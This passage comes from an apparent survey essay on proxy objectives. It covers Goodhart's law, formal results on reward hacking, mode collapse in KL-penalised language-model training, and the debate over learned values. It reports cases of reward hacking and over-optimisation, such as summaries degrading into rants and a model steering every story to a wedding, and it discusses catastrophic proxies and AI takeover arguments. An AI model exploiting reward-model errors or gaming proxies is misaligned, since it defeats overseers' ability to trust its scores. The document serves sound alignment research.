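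Neth proposes two simpler conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state that maximises true value has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, optimising the proxy then cannot lead to the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. Optimising the proxy then leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing. Neth gives the example of an academic department that maximises its number of publications. The department can perhaps tolerate a small drop in the significance of each paper, but if significance reaches its minimum, no number of papers will make up for it.

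These conditions fit the recommendation example better. If true value is a sum and the designers omit only diversity, Minimal Balance holds because the best state includes 5 units of diversity. Actual Balance fails because a state with no diversity can be worth 17.3, more than the starting value of 16. If value is a product, both conditions hold. Harm can still occur when Actual Balance fails. If the designers omit both diversity and well-being from the sum, the condition fails because losing either one alone could leave people better off than at the start, but losing both leaves them worse off, at 14.1.

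Neth acknowledges that the model includes no uncertainty and nobody who reacts strategically to the optimiser, and that the theorems describe only where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to do damage. The model also covers only proxies that count some attributes and drop the rest. A proxy could instead include every attribute but combine them wrongly, or agree with true value almost everywhere but be badly wrong in a few places.

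### Objectives that are almost right

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of proxy in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine researchers who train an agent, check that its values are close enough to human values, and then let it optimise the world with ever greater power. They call the agent's values *catastrophic* if, whatever optimisation method it uses, the expected value of the outcome to humans falls to that of the worst possible state as its power grows.

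In the simplest version, there are finitely many states, which humans score from 0 to 1, and the researchers can guarantee that the agent scores all but a small share of them exactly as humans do. In the example, an agent controls two railway switches, one for each of two trains. Humans give 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two states in which only one train turns, and 0 to the state in which both turn and crash. The agent gives the first three states the same scores as humans but gives the crash 1.0. It therefore scores 75 per cent of the states correctly but will always cause the crash, because that is the state it scores highest.

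In general, if humans regard no state as perfect, one wrong score is enough for catastrophe. With twenty switches, an agent could agree with people about all but one of more than a million arrangements and still be catastrophic. Catastrophe takes more disagreements if humans regard some states as perfect and use at least three different scores overall. The agent then has to disagree about every perfect state and also overrate the worst state, so the number of disagreements needed rises with the number of perfect states. If 100 states out of 1,000 were perfect, it would need at least 101 disagreements.

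Most real quantities vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues also consider a world with infinitely many states, in which the scores change smoothly from one state to the next. Suppose that, for a randomly chosen state, the agent's score is guaranteed to be within some tolerance of the human score, except with some small probability. However small the tolerance and the probability, a catastrophic proxy exists. One such proxy matches the human scores except that it has a very thin spike at the worst state, tall enough to make that state the agent's favourite, and the old peak is slightly lower so that nothing ties with the spike. If the spike covers a millionth of the possibilities, a thousand random tests have about one chance in a thousand of landing on it, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will find it.

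The construction works because the guarantee covers most states, not all of them. Suppose the researchers could guarantee that the human and agent scores never differed by more than 0.05. The best state by human standards scores 1, so the agent would give it at least 0.95. The agent would rate its own favourite state at least that highly, so humans would give that state at least 0.90. This would rule out catastrophe, but sampling can't provide such a guarantee because there could always be a spike between the samples.

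Cross and colleagues' third set-up is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. The agent cares about every attribute that humans care about, and always prefers more of each, but it may trade them off at different rates than humans do. For any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, there can be an agent of this kind that likes that state best. The worst case is therefore as bad as whichever of these states humans like least. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. One possible version buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction altogether to serve more meals.

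In the recommendation example, the least valuable state of this kind has 10 of one attribute and none of the other three. Its total is 10, well below the 17.3 that people get when the objective omits diversity but weights everything else correctly. Listing every value is therefore not a protection by itself. However, an agent with the full list can bring about the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has an odd shape, which Cross and colleagues call possible "but not terribly natural".

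These theorems all prove that harmful proxies exist, but they give no reason to think that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues make this point themselves, and they expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would be well aligned with people. Estimating the danger would require knowing how probable each proxy is, and assuming that training favours simple functions is not enough to determine that. The assumption would count against an arbitrary spike at the worst state, but the formal measure of simplicity depends on the choice of a reference computer, and Cross and colleagues note that this choice can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes. They would need a stronger assumption about what a real training process favours. Their results do show that a very high rate of agreement in tests is not enough to infer that unlimited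 optimisation would be safe.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

The spike and the shared budget are different reasons a measure can stop tracking its goal. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such reasons into four variants of Goodhart's law in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how each one arises.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a score is the true value plus some noise, so picking the highest score partly means picking the option with the most favourable error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that how much this matters depends on how the errors are distributed. If true value and error both follow bell curves of the same width, centred on zero, an option that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. The score exaggerates, but a higher score still means a higher expected true value. If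 very large errors are much more common than very large true values, however, the top options score highly mostly because of their errors. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the true value, true value tends to fall as the score rises among the top scorers.

*Causal* Goodhart comes from mistaking a correlation for a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to use length as a sign of quality. Training a language model against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

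In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure stops tracking the value among unfamiliar options, as Carlsmith discussed. Demski and Garrabrant find this especially worrying because the problem may not appear under weak optimisation. The thin spike is a pure case. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the measure. This can happen even if the designers have no enemies, because a search through a rich enough set of programs will include some that do this.

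According to Demski and Garrabrant, the variants tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A designer who has dealt with the regressional variant may therefore still meet the others later. The standard remedy for regressional Goodhart is to discount each score by the amount of error it probably contains. This works only if the designer's assumptions about the errors are sound, and they are least likely to be sound for options nobody has seen before.

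Neth connects these variants to Theorem 1. The theorem requires the proxy to rise with whatever it counts, but true value need not rise with those things. It therefore applies when a designer cares only about *x* but rewards *y* because the two have usually gone together. If both draw on the same limited resources, the optimiser reduces *x* to its minimum to free resources for more *y*. Competition for resources is one reason a correlation that held for years can disappear once somebody optimises for the proxy.

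### When can no improvement in the proxy do harm?

Training often stops early or gets stuck before reaching the optimum, so a designer might want a stronger assurance that no improvement in the proxy, at any stage, lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of *policies* (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders, and *unhackable* if no such pair exists.

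Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot may skip the kitchen, but hacking is impossible because a choice that scores higher on the request is never worse for the owner than one that scores lower. If the owner asks only for the attic, hacking is possible because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Wrong weights can also be safe or unsafe. A proxy that counts all rooms equally is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot still prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone.

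These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. For the owner who asked for the attic and the bedroom, one policy cleans the kitchen for certain, which scores 0 on the request and is worth 1 to the owner. Another tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads, which on average scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. The coin toss scores higher on the request, but the owner is better off with the clean kitchen.

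Skalse and colleagues prove that, if every randomised policy is available, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one assigns every policy the same value. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviour. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other, and randomising makes small changes of every kind available. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not remove the problem.

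The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a total reward that adds up over time. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, at least one useful unhackable pair exists, although it may not be the pair a designer has in mind. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is very cautious, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks any two policies the wrong way round, even if the loss is tiny or no training process would ever move from one policy to the other.

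Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, regard that definition as clearly too restrictive, because they think it should matter whether the proxy was reasonable to begin with and how bad the result is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a version in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy does worse than that policy. If the reference is the recommendation system's original state, with a value of 16, then omitting diversity alone is not hacking, since it leads to 17.3. Omitting well-being too would be hacking, provided the proxy had tracked true value beforehand. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, both proxies are hackable. That stricter standard suits someone who needs a guarantee, but the looser one is closer to what people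 usually mean when they say a system has gone wrong.

### Whether simple models can settle the larger claim

Some people who worry about AI believe that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction, which is a much stronger claim than any of these theorems. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state this hypothesis in *Extinction Risks from AI* but take no position on whether it is true. They ask what a model would have to contain to be useful for evaluating the usual argument for it.

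Suppose someone predicts that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test that prediction, however precise it is otherwise. According to Kovarik and colleagues, the argument about extinction similarly relies on several features of the real world. Concepts such as "human" and "happy" are hard to define in physical terms. Almost anything can be taken apart for its resources, including what people need to survive. A powerful agent can get round restrictions, for example by persuading people to act for it, copying itself, or using some effect its designers did not know about. A useful model needs all three features in some form, with at least one way round the restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues do not accept an agent crashing its boat in CoastRunners as a stand-in for extinction.

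Each added feature makes a model harder to analyse, and "Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" suggests that any model with all of them would be too complicated for anyone to prove much about. The most informative experiments might require building the dangerous system. The paper therefore raises the possibility that the risk is invisible to science.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model falls short of this standard. It represents diversity and well-being as numbers, so nobody has to define them, and it contains no people whom a robot could persuade or who could resist. But it was not designed to predict extinction, and Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might learn something by splitting the argument into parts and studying each with a manageable model. Theorem 1 bears on one such part, the step from a misspecified goal to taking resources away from everything else. A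 model of the next step would have to include people who need those resources to stay alive.

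## Why does maximising favour repetition over variety?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser moves resources from whatever its objective omits to what the objective counts. It could use them for many different things or for many copies of one thing. Which option scores higher depends on how the objective adds up value, and the most common method favours copies.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose an agent has 100 units of a resource and can make two things with it. Option A yields 10 points per unit and option B yields 9. If the last copy of each thing counts as much as the first, putting everything into A earns 1,000 points and an even split earns 950. Each unit moved from A to B loses a point, so an agent maximising points puts nothing into B, and would do the same if B yielded 9.99. If the yields were equal, every split would score the same, and the agent would still have no reason to prefer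 a mixture.

Now suppose that value grows with the square root of the units given to each option. Giving *x* units to A and the rest to B earns 10√*x* + 9√(100 − *x*). The first few units of B are now worth more than the last few units of A, so the agent does best by shifting units from A to B until one more unit would add the same amount to either. That happens at a ratio of 10² to 9², or about 55 units to 45. The total is then about 135, against 100 for A alone. A maximiser can therefore produce variety if its objective has diminishing returns to each kind of thing. Defenders of variety apply this sort of discount to replayed experiences.

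An objective that scores items one at a time and adds up the scores cannot discount repetition. Replacing every item in a collection with a copy of the highest scorer never lowers the total. Adjusting the individual scores does not help. Suppose someone shares Chisholm's preference for a painting and a piece of music over two identical paintings, and also prefers the mixed pair to the same music twice. The first preference requires the music to score higher than the painting, and the second requires the opposite.

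The square root avoids this because the value of the next unit depends on how many of that kind already exist. But somebody then has to decide what counts as the same kind, which is the central difficulty with rewarding diversity across a set.

### Rewards for single answers

A language model's policy assigns probabilities to possible answers, and its expected reward is the average of the answers' rewards, weighted by those probabilities. This average can't exceed the highest reward for any single answer. If one answer has a reward of 1 and another has 0.99, a model that gives each half the time averages 0.995, while one that always gives the first averages 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) observes that maximising reward alone therefore turns a language model into a degenerate distribution, with its probability concentrated on very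 few outputs.

Repeating the same answer is desirable for a sum with one correct answer, but it is a failure when someone asks for a short story, or for all the hypotheses that fit some data. Researchers call it *mode collapse* when a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds even though many others would be equally good.

Maximising expected reward does not favour variety even when two answers tie exactly. If both earn a reward of 1, always giving the first, always giving the second and tossing a coin to choose between them all have the same expected reward. Which of these the model ends up doing depends on where it started and how it learns.

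### What the KL penalty does

Developers usually subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training then tries to maximise

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*)/*p*_ref(*y*)],

where *p*(*y*) is the model's probability of giving answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward for that answer, *p*_ref(*y*) is its probability under the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This means that *r*(*y*) − β ln[*p*(*y*)/*p*_ref(*y*)] must be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

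*p*(*y*) = *p*_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and Perez read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. A small β makes the evidence count for a great deal.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and 60 per cent of people prefer the first. Reward models usually represent this preference as a reward difference equal to the logarithm of the odds, here ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The formula then makes the first answer 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as the second. If β is 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. If β is 0.1, the ratio is 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the trained model gives the first answer 98 per cent of the time.

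| Share of people preferring the first answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51 to 49 preference between two synonyms makes the less preferred one nearly disappear.

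They blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. That is a little misleading, since removing the penalty would raise the 98 per cent to 100. Their more specific complaint is that the penalty applies a single weight, β, to two rewards, one for spreading probability widely (high *entropy*) and one for choosing answers that are likely under the reference model. A developer who lowers β to let the model move further from the reference also weakens the reward for spread.

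Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the spread a separate weight, α. In the two-answer example the ratio becomes 1.5^(1/α), so setting α to 1 restores the 60/40 split whatever β is. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to compare it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model but has the same optimum as training with one. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. On all nine plots, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with its *temperature* raised, the usual way of making word choice more random.

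Variety also helped with hard problems. If 60 per cent of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40 per cent use another, a collapsed model may use the first technique every time, even on a problem that needs the second. On the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10 per cent with 128 attempts at each question. Ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium questions.

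Exact proportionality was not the best setting either. Quality fell as α rose towards 1, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. In one dataset used in the study, raters disagreed about 37 per cent of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. Exaggerating the majority view cancels out some of these errors, as a vote would. A model may be right to preserve a 60/40 split in preference between two synonyms, but it probably should not preserve one over whether an answer is correct.

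### Small gaps and exact ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula but concentrate on the ratio between any two answers:

ln[*p*(*y*₁)/*p*(*y*₂)] = ln[*p*_ref(*y*₁)/*p*_ref(*y*₂)] + [*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)]/β.

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy can still strongly favour one of them. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, it is more than 10⁴³ times as likely to produce the higher-reward answer as the other.

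If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and β has no effect on the ratio. This is usually the case when a program checks answers and awards 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. A correct proof that the reference model wrote a fifteenth as often as another correct proof will remain a fifteenth as common, however much the penalty is loosened to encourage variety.

When answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which difference matters more. In one simulation, an answer earning 0.75 starts out nearly seven times as likely as an answer earning 1. The formula predicts that the two will be equally common when β is about 0.13, and in the simulation the higher-reward answer became the more common one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

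GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction in which developers measure KL divergence changes the optimum but does not reliably restore variety, because the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more. Many researchers had blamed the loss of variety on the direction, which affects the result because KL divergence is not symmetrical. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has neglected other divergences as a way to stop training from worsening models' results over several attempts while it improves their first attempts.

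GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the answers above a quality threshold, MARA selects the one with the highest probability under the reference model as an anchor. Every other answer above the threshold gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus of β times the logarithm of the ratio between the anchor's probability and its own under that model. The bonus cancels the reference model's bias, so all the good answers are equally likely at the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also chooses the rewards in a simple two-peaked example, so that the penalised optimum is exactly the mixture the designer wanted. The penalty therefore does not force collapse on its own, but the designer has to build the desired spread into the rewards.

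One test of MARA used a task with an obvious right result. A 3-billion-parameter language model had to write either 1 or 2 at random, and earned a full reward for either. With the ordinary method, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers in all but one of the runs, usually 1, which it had favoured before training. With MARA, it wrote the two numbers almost equally often in many runs.

Results on realistic tasks were more modest. Training a small chat model on open-ended requests with a version of MARA raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.0 to 4.6, while two standard methods left it at about 3.9. But on a measure of variety based on similarity of meaning, every trained model, including those trained with MARA, scored below the untrained one. In a search for drug molecules, MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm,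 but the number of structurally distinct groups hardly changed.

### Possible but almost never produced

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning and another to detect it, and they want the first to keep varying its errors. Their proof uses the same formula. If the reference model gives an answer a nonzero probability, multiplying that probability by an exponential can't make it zero, so the answer still has a nonzero probability at the penalised optimum.

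Both conclusions are correct because one concerns whether an answer can appear and the other concerns how often it does. In the 80/20 example with β at 0.1, the minority's answer keeps a probability of about one in a million. Juneja and colleagues prove that it remains possible, but a user who asked a hundred times would almost certainly never see it. They also note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty weakens. A guarantee against zero is useful for the error-writing model if its designers keep the penalty strong, but someone who wants to hear a range of answers cares about the share each one gets.

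The formula also describes an optimum, which real training may never reach. The experiment with 1s and 2s shows that training can end up somewhere worse. Both numbers earned the same reward, so at the optimum the model should have kept writing them in their original ratio. Unless the untrained model hardly ever wrote one of them, something during training must have pushed the model away from that ratio.

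### How one of two equal answers wins

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model learns only from the answers it produces, so it reinforces a common answer more often than a rare one. In their idealised model of training, the logarithm of the ratio between answers A and B changes at the rate

*p*_A*a*_A − *p*_B*a*_B,

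where *a* is an answer's *advantage*, its reward minus the model's current average reward. If A and B are equally good but A is more common, the rate is positive and A pulls ahead.

Consider a model that gives a correct answer A 30 per cent of the time, an equally correct answer B 10 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Under this rule, when the wrong answer has fallen to 1 per cent, A has risen to 95 per cent and B has fallen to 4 per cent. The ratio of A to B has grown from 3:1 to about 24:1, although both answers earn the same reward. The KL-penalised optimum would have kept it at 3:1. A penalty should in principle pull the ratio back, but a weak one does so slowly, and developers may stop training long before it has had much effect.

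Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their equation does not support a claim that strong. If every answer earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the ratio would not change. The ratio drifts only if some answers earn less, and the drift slows as the model stops producing them. Most real tasks have plenty of wrong answers, so this qualification may make little difference in practice.

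Their fix is to divide each reward by the current probability of the answer that earned it. In the example, a correct B would at first earn 10 and a correct A only 3.3. The rarer answer then catches up, and training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward, which here means half each. In practice, they estimate the probabilities by counting how often each answer appears in a group of samples. An answer's reward therefore depends on the rest of the group, which is not possible when each answer is scored on its own.

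The researchers tested this on puzzles with many valid solutions, such as finding every causal diagram consistent with some observations. A 4-billion-parameter language model trained with GRPO, a widely used method, recovered 16 per cent of the valid causal diagrams, 32 per cent of the valid three-dimensional structures and 10 per cent of the valid logical expressions. Dividing the reward for each answer by its probability raised these figures to 44, 90 and 61 per cent. The causal result ranged from 18 to 44 per cent depending on the group size and the cap on the reward for a rare answer.

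Sinha and colleagues' molecule results are harder to interpret. On the more restrictive of two drug-design tasks, they report that the standard algorithm found one suitable molecule and their own found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues ran the same standard algorithm on a task with the same name and quality threshold, and it found 5,433. Sinha and colleagues allowed only 5,000 evaluations, but that limit doesn't explain the gap, because the algorithm found its first hundred suitable molecules after about 1,400 evaluations in the other study. Some other difference in set-up must have severely reduced the baseline's performance, so the comparison is weak evidence for the fix.

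People also don't always want a model to give answers with probability in proportion to their reward. Suppose one answer earns 1 and a hundred mediocre answers earn 0.1 each. The mediocre answers together earn ten times as much as the best one, so the model would give the best answer only 9 per cent of the time. This problem doesn't arise in the puzzles, because a solution earns either 1 or 0. MARA avoids it by equalising only the answers above a threshold, but the designer has to choose that threshold.

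### The most probable text

Language models could be repetitive well before developers commonly trained them on rewards. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Ari Holtzman and colleagues had a model continue passages by searching for the most probable text. The continuations were bland and often repeated the same sentence over and over. Each repetition raised the probability that the model assigned to another. Human writing, by contrast, regularly used words to which the model assigned a low probability.

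The most probable sequence can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Yet that sequence would occur less than once in 10²² attempts, and a typical run has about 40 tails. Searching for the most probable text similarly removes the less likely words that appear throughout normal writing.

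Holtzman and colleagues recommended drawing each word at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90 per cent. This method, *nucleus sampling*, and others like it became common, but they did not end the problem. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) describes mode collapse as a persistent challenge, with symptoms ranging from loops to a gradual loss of diversity.

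Sampling can recover only the variety that remains in the model's probabilities. If training has left one of two answers with a probability of 98 per cent, sampling from the unaltered probabilities will produce that answer about 98 times in 100. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, but it also makes words that make no sense in context more likely. When Slocum and colleagues raised their DPO model's temperature to 1.4 and asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, one story broke down into fragments of computer code.

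## Does learning values from human judgements avoid the problem?

Most of the arguments so far assume an objective that leaves something out. But developers of language models now rarely list values by hand. They train a network on a vast amount of human writing and then on human judgements, which makes it much harder to omit a whole value, such as boredom. If a machine can learn what people care about the way it learns grammar, incomplete lists of values may no longer be a concern.

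### From wishes to learned concepts

Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows the older picture most clearly. A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he owns an Outcome Pump, a device that makes whatever he specifies more likely. It doesn't understand English, so he shows it her photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because nobody can tell in advance which of their values a plan will threaten.

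Katja Grace doubts that mistakes of this kind tell us much about learned values. She suggests that leaving consciousness out of a description of the good is like leaving nostrils out of a written description of a face. A system that has learned from photographs also has an imperfect idea of a face, but the faces it produces usually look very much like faces. She expects the errors in learned values to be similarly mild.

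Grace also questions the assumption that an AI system will take over suddenly and keep its initial values forever. Companies and political movements already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure restrain them. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct them faster than their influence grows.

Yudkowsky thinks it would be hard to get an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at around 5 per cent, replies that training data contain almost no examples of people copying strawberries but a huge number of examples of people acting on human values. He argues that human values should therefore be much easier to instil.

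Pope also denies that training usually produces a system that wants a high score. A language model trained to predict text doesn't try to find text that is easy to predict. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that would find human happiness rewarding, as judged from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would have worked, but he thinks the objection misunderstands reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it during training, so rewarding a machine for real smiles need not make it want microscopic ones.

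### Drawing a face and maximising one

Grace's comparison is about producing a typical face, whereas a maximiser would look for the image that a face detector scores highest. One commenter on her argument proposed testing whether the image that a classifier scores as most cat-like looks like a cat.

Learning from human judgements generally does not avoid the problem in ordinary classifiers. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that freely adjusting an image to excite part of a network produces noise and meaningless fine patterns, to which the network responds strongly. The images become recognisable when the search has to stay closer to natural images. The network may classify photographs very well, but its training did not teach it to give low scores to images that no camera would produce.

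This gap can shrink. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) used a classifier trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. Maximising its score for a category produced recognisable pictures of that category. So a learned concept can withstand a good deal of optimisation if its training includes attempts to exploit it, but this result doesn't show whether it would withstand a stronger search.

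John Wentworth and Rohin Shah, two alignment researchers, disagreed about how far such progress would go. Wentworth argued that "slightly wrong" has no fixed meaning, because two descriptions of value that are close together in a network's internal representation may be disastrously far apart by human standards. Shah replied that machine learning is good at learning which things are alike, and that a vision system with rich enough data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth accepted this for trees but not for values. Much of their remaining disagreement was about evidence. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, whereas Wentworth wanted a way to check. He compared relying on past successes to building the world's largest bridge without simulating it first.

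### Knowing values and pursuing them

By 2023 language models could answer many moral questions sensibly, and they usually did what a user meant even when the literal request was different. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should make people who had found the Outcome Pump persuasive more optimistic. A system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would give its judgement to anyone who asked. Barnett expected its successors to rate outcomes about as well as an average person, and so to provide an adequate "human value function".

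He calls building such a function *value identification*, and quotes earlier work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, that treated it as difficult. He argues that the institute once described two hard problems, specifying the right objective and getting a system to pursue it, and that the first now looks easier than it did. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

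Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting values into a system's preferences, and that complexity matters because complicated values are harder to put there than simple ones. In his analogy, better predictions help about as much as smoother ball-bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. In 2024 he added a note to the Outcome Pump story saying that it was about what an AI has to want and implied nothing about what an AI could predict. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said the institute never doubted that advanced AI would understand people.

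Others in the discussion asked what a queryable function would be good for. Someone summarised Barnett's position as a short program that calls GPT and asks it what is good. A critic pointed out that an equally short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered. Barnett's defenders said that a person on the telephone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. A further objection was that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones, and that the relevant test is whether good goals have become easier to instil *relative to* the others.

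Barnett's evidence has another problem, which doesn't depend on what language models want. He defines value identification as finding a function that "can be optimized safely", but he observed GPT-4 giving reasonable answers about situations that people described to it. Cross and colleagues' theorems show that a judge can be right about nearly every such situation and still give its highest score to something terrible. Testing whether real learned judges have this flaw requires searching for the outcomes they score highest and checking whether those are terrible.

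### Pushing on a reward model

Preference training performs such a search, and a language model can exploit errors in the reward model without wanting reward. Pope's argument about motives therefore gives limited reassurance here, and he acknowledges that people often don't know the exact shape of the reward functions their systems learn from.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to write summaries of Reddit posts that a reward model would score highly. They used KL penalties of different strengths to vary how far each model was optimised for that score.

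A little optimisation against the reward model produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted ever greater approval while people's actual approval fell, until its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The most heavily optimised summaries were misspelt rants, and some ended with nearly the same plea to change a bad policy, although they were supposed to summarise unrelated posts.

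The same experiments also support Grace. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward model with ROUGE, a hand-written formula that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. They generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they used the reward model. Learning the objective from people made it considerably harder to exploit.

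While Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, researchers there accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model's text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The story usually led to the wedding in a sensible way, but at least once the model broke off its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

Christiano's explanation is that the scorer judged sentiment poorly and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring continuation of any story. Better data on other happy events might have made a different ending score highest, but a scorer that rates one story at a time would still not have rewarded a variety of endings.

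Each wedding story could seem acceptable to someone who read only that one. A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training) observes that the model's individual words may even have been about as unpredictable as those of other models. The stories could take all sorts of odd turns before the wedding, so measuring the randomness of each next word could miss the repetition, which is obvious to anyone who reads several of them.

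### Two fitted curves

Collecting human judgements at every stage of optimisation is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in their study of over-optimisation. They treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

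They optimised either by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, or by reinforcement learning, which, unlike best-of-*n*, changes the language model itself. To compare degrees of optimisation, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original one, using a distance *d* equal to the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing the best of 10 answers gives a *d* of about 1.2, and the best of 1,000 gives about 2.4.

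The change in gold score closely followed a simple curve in each case:

best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

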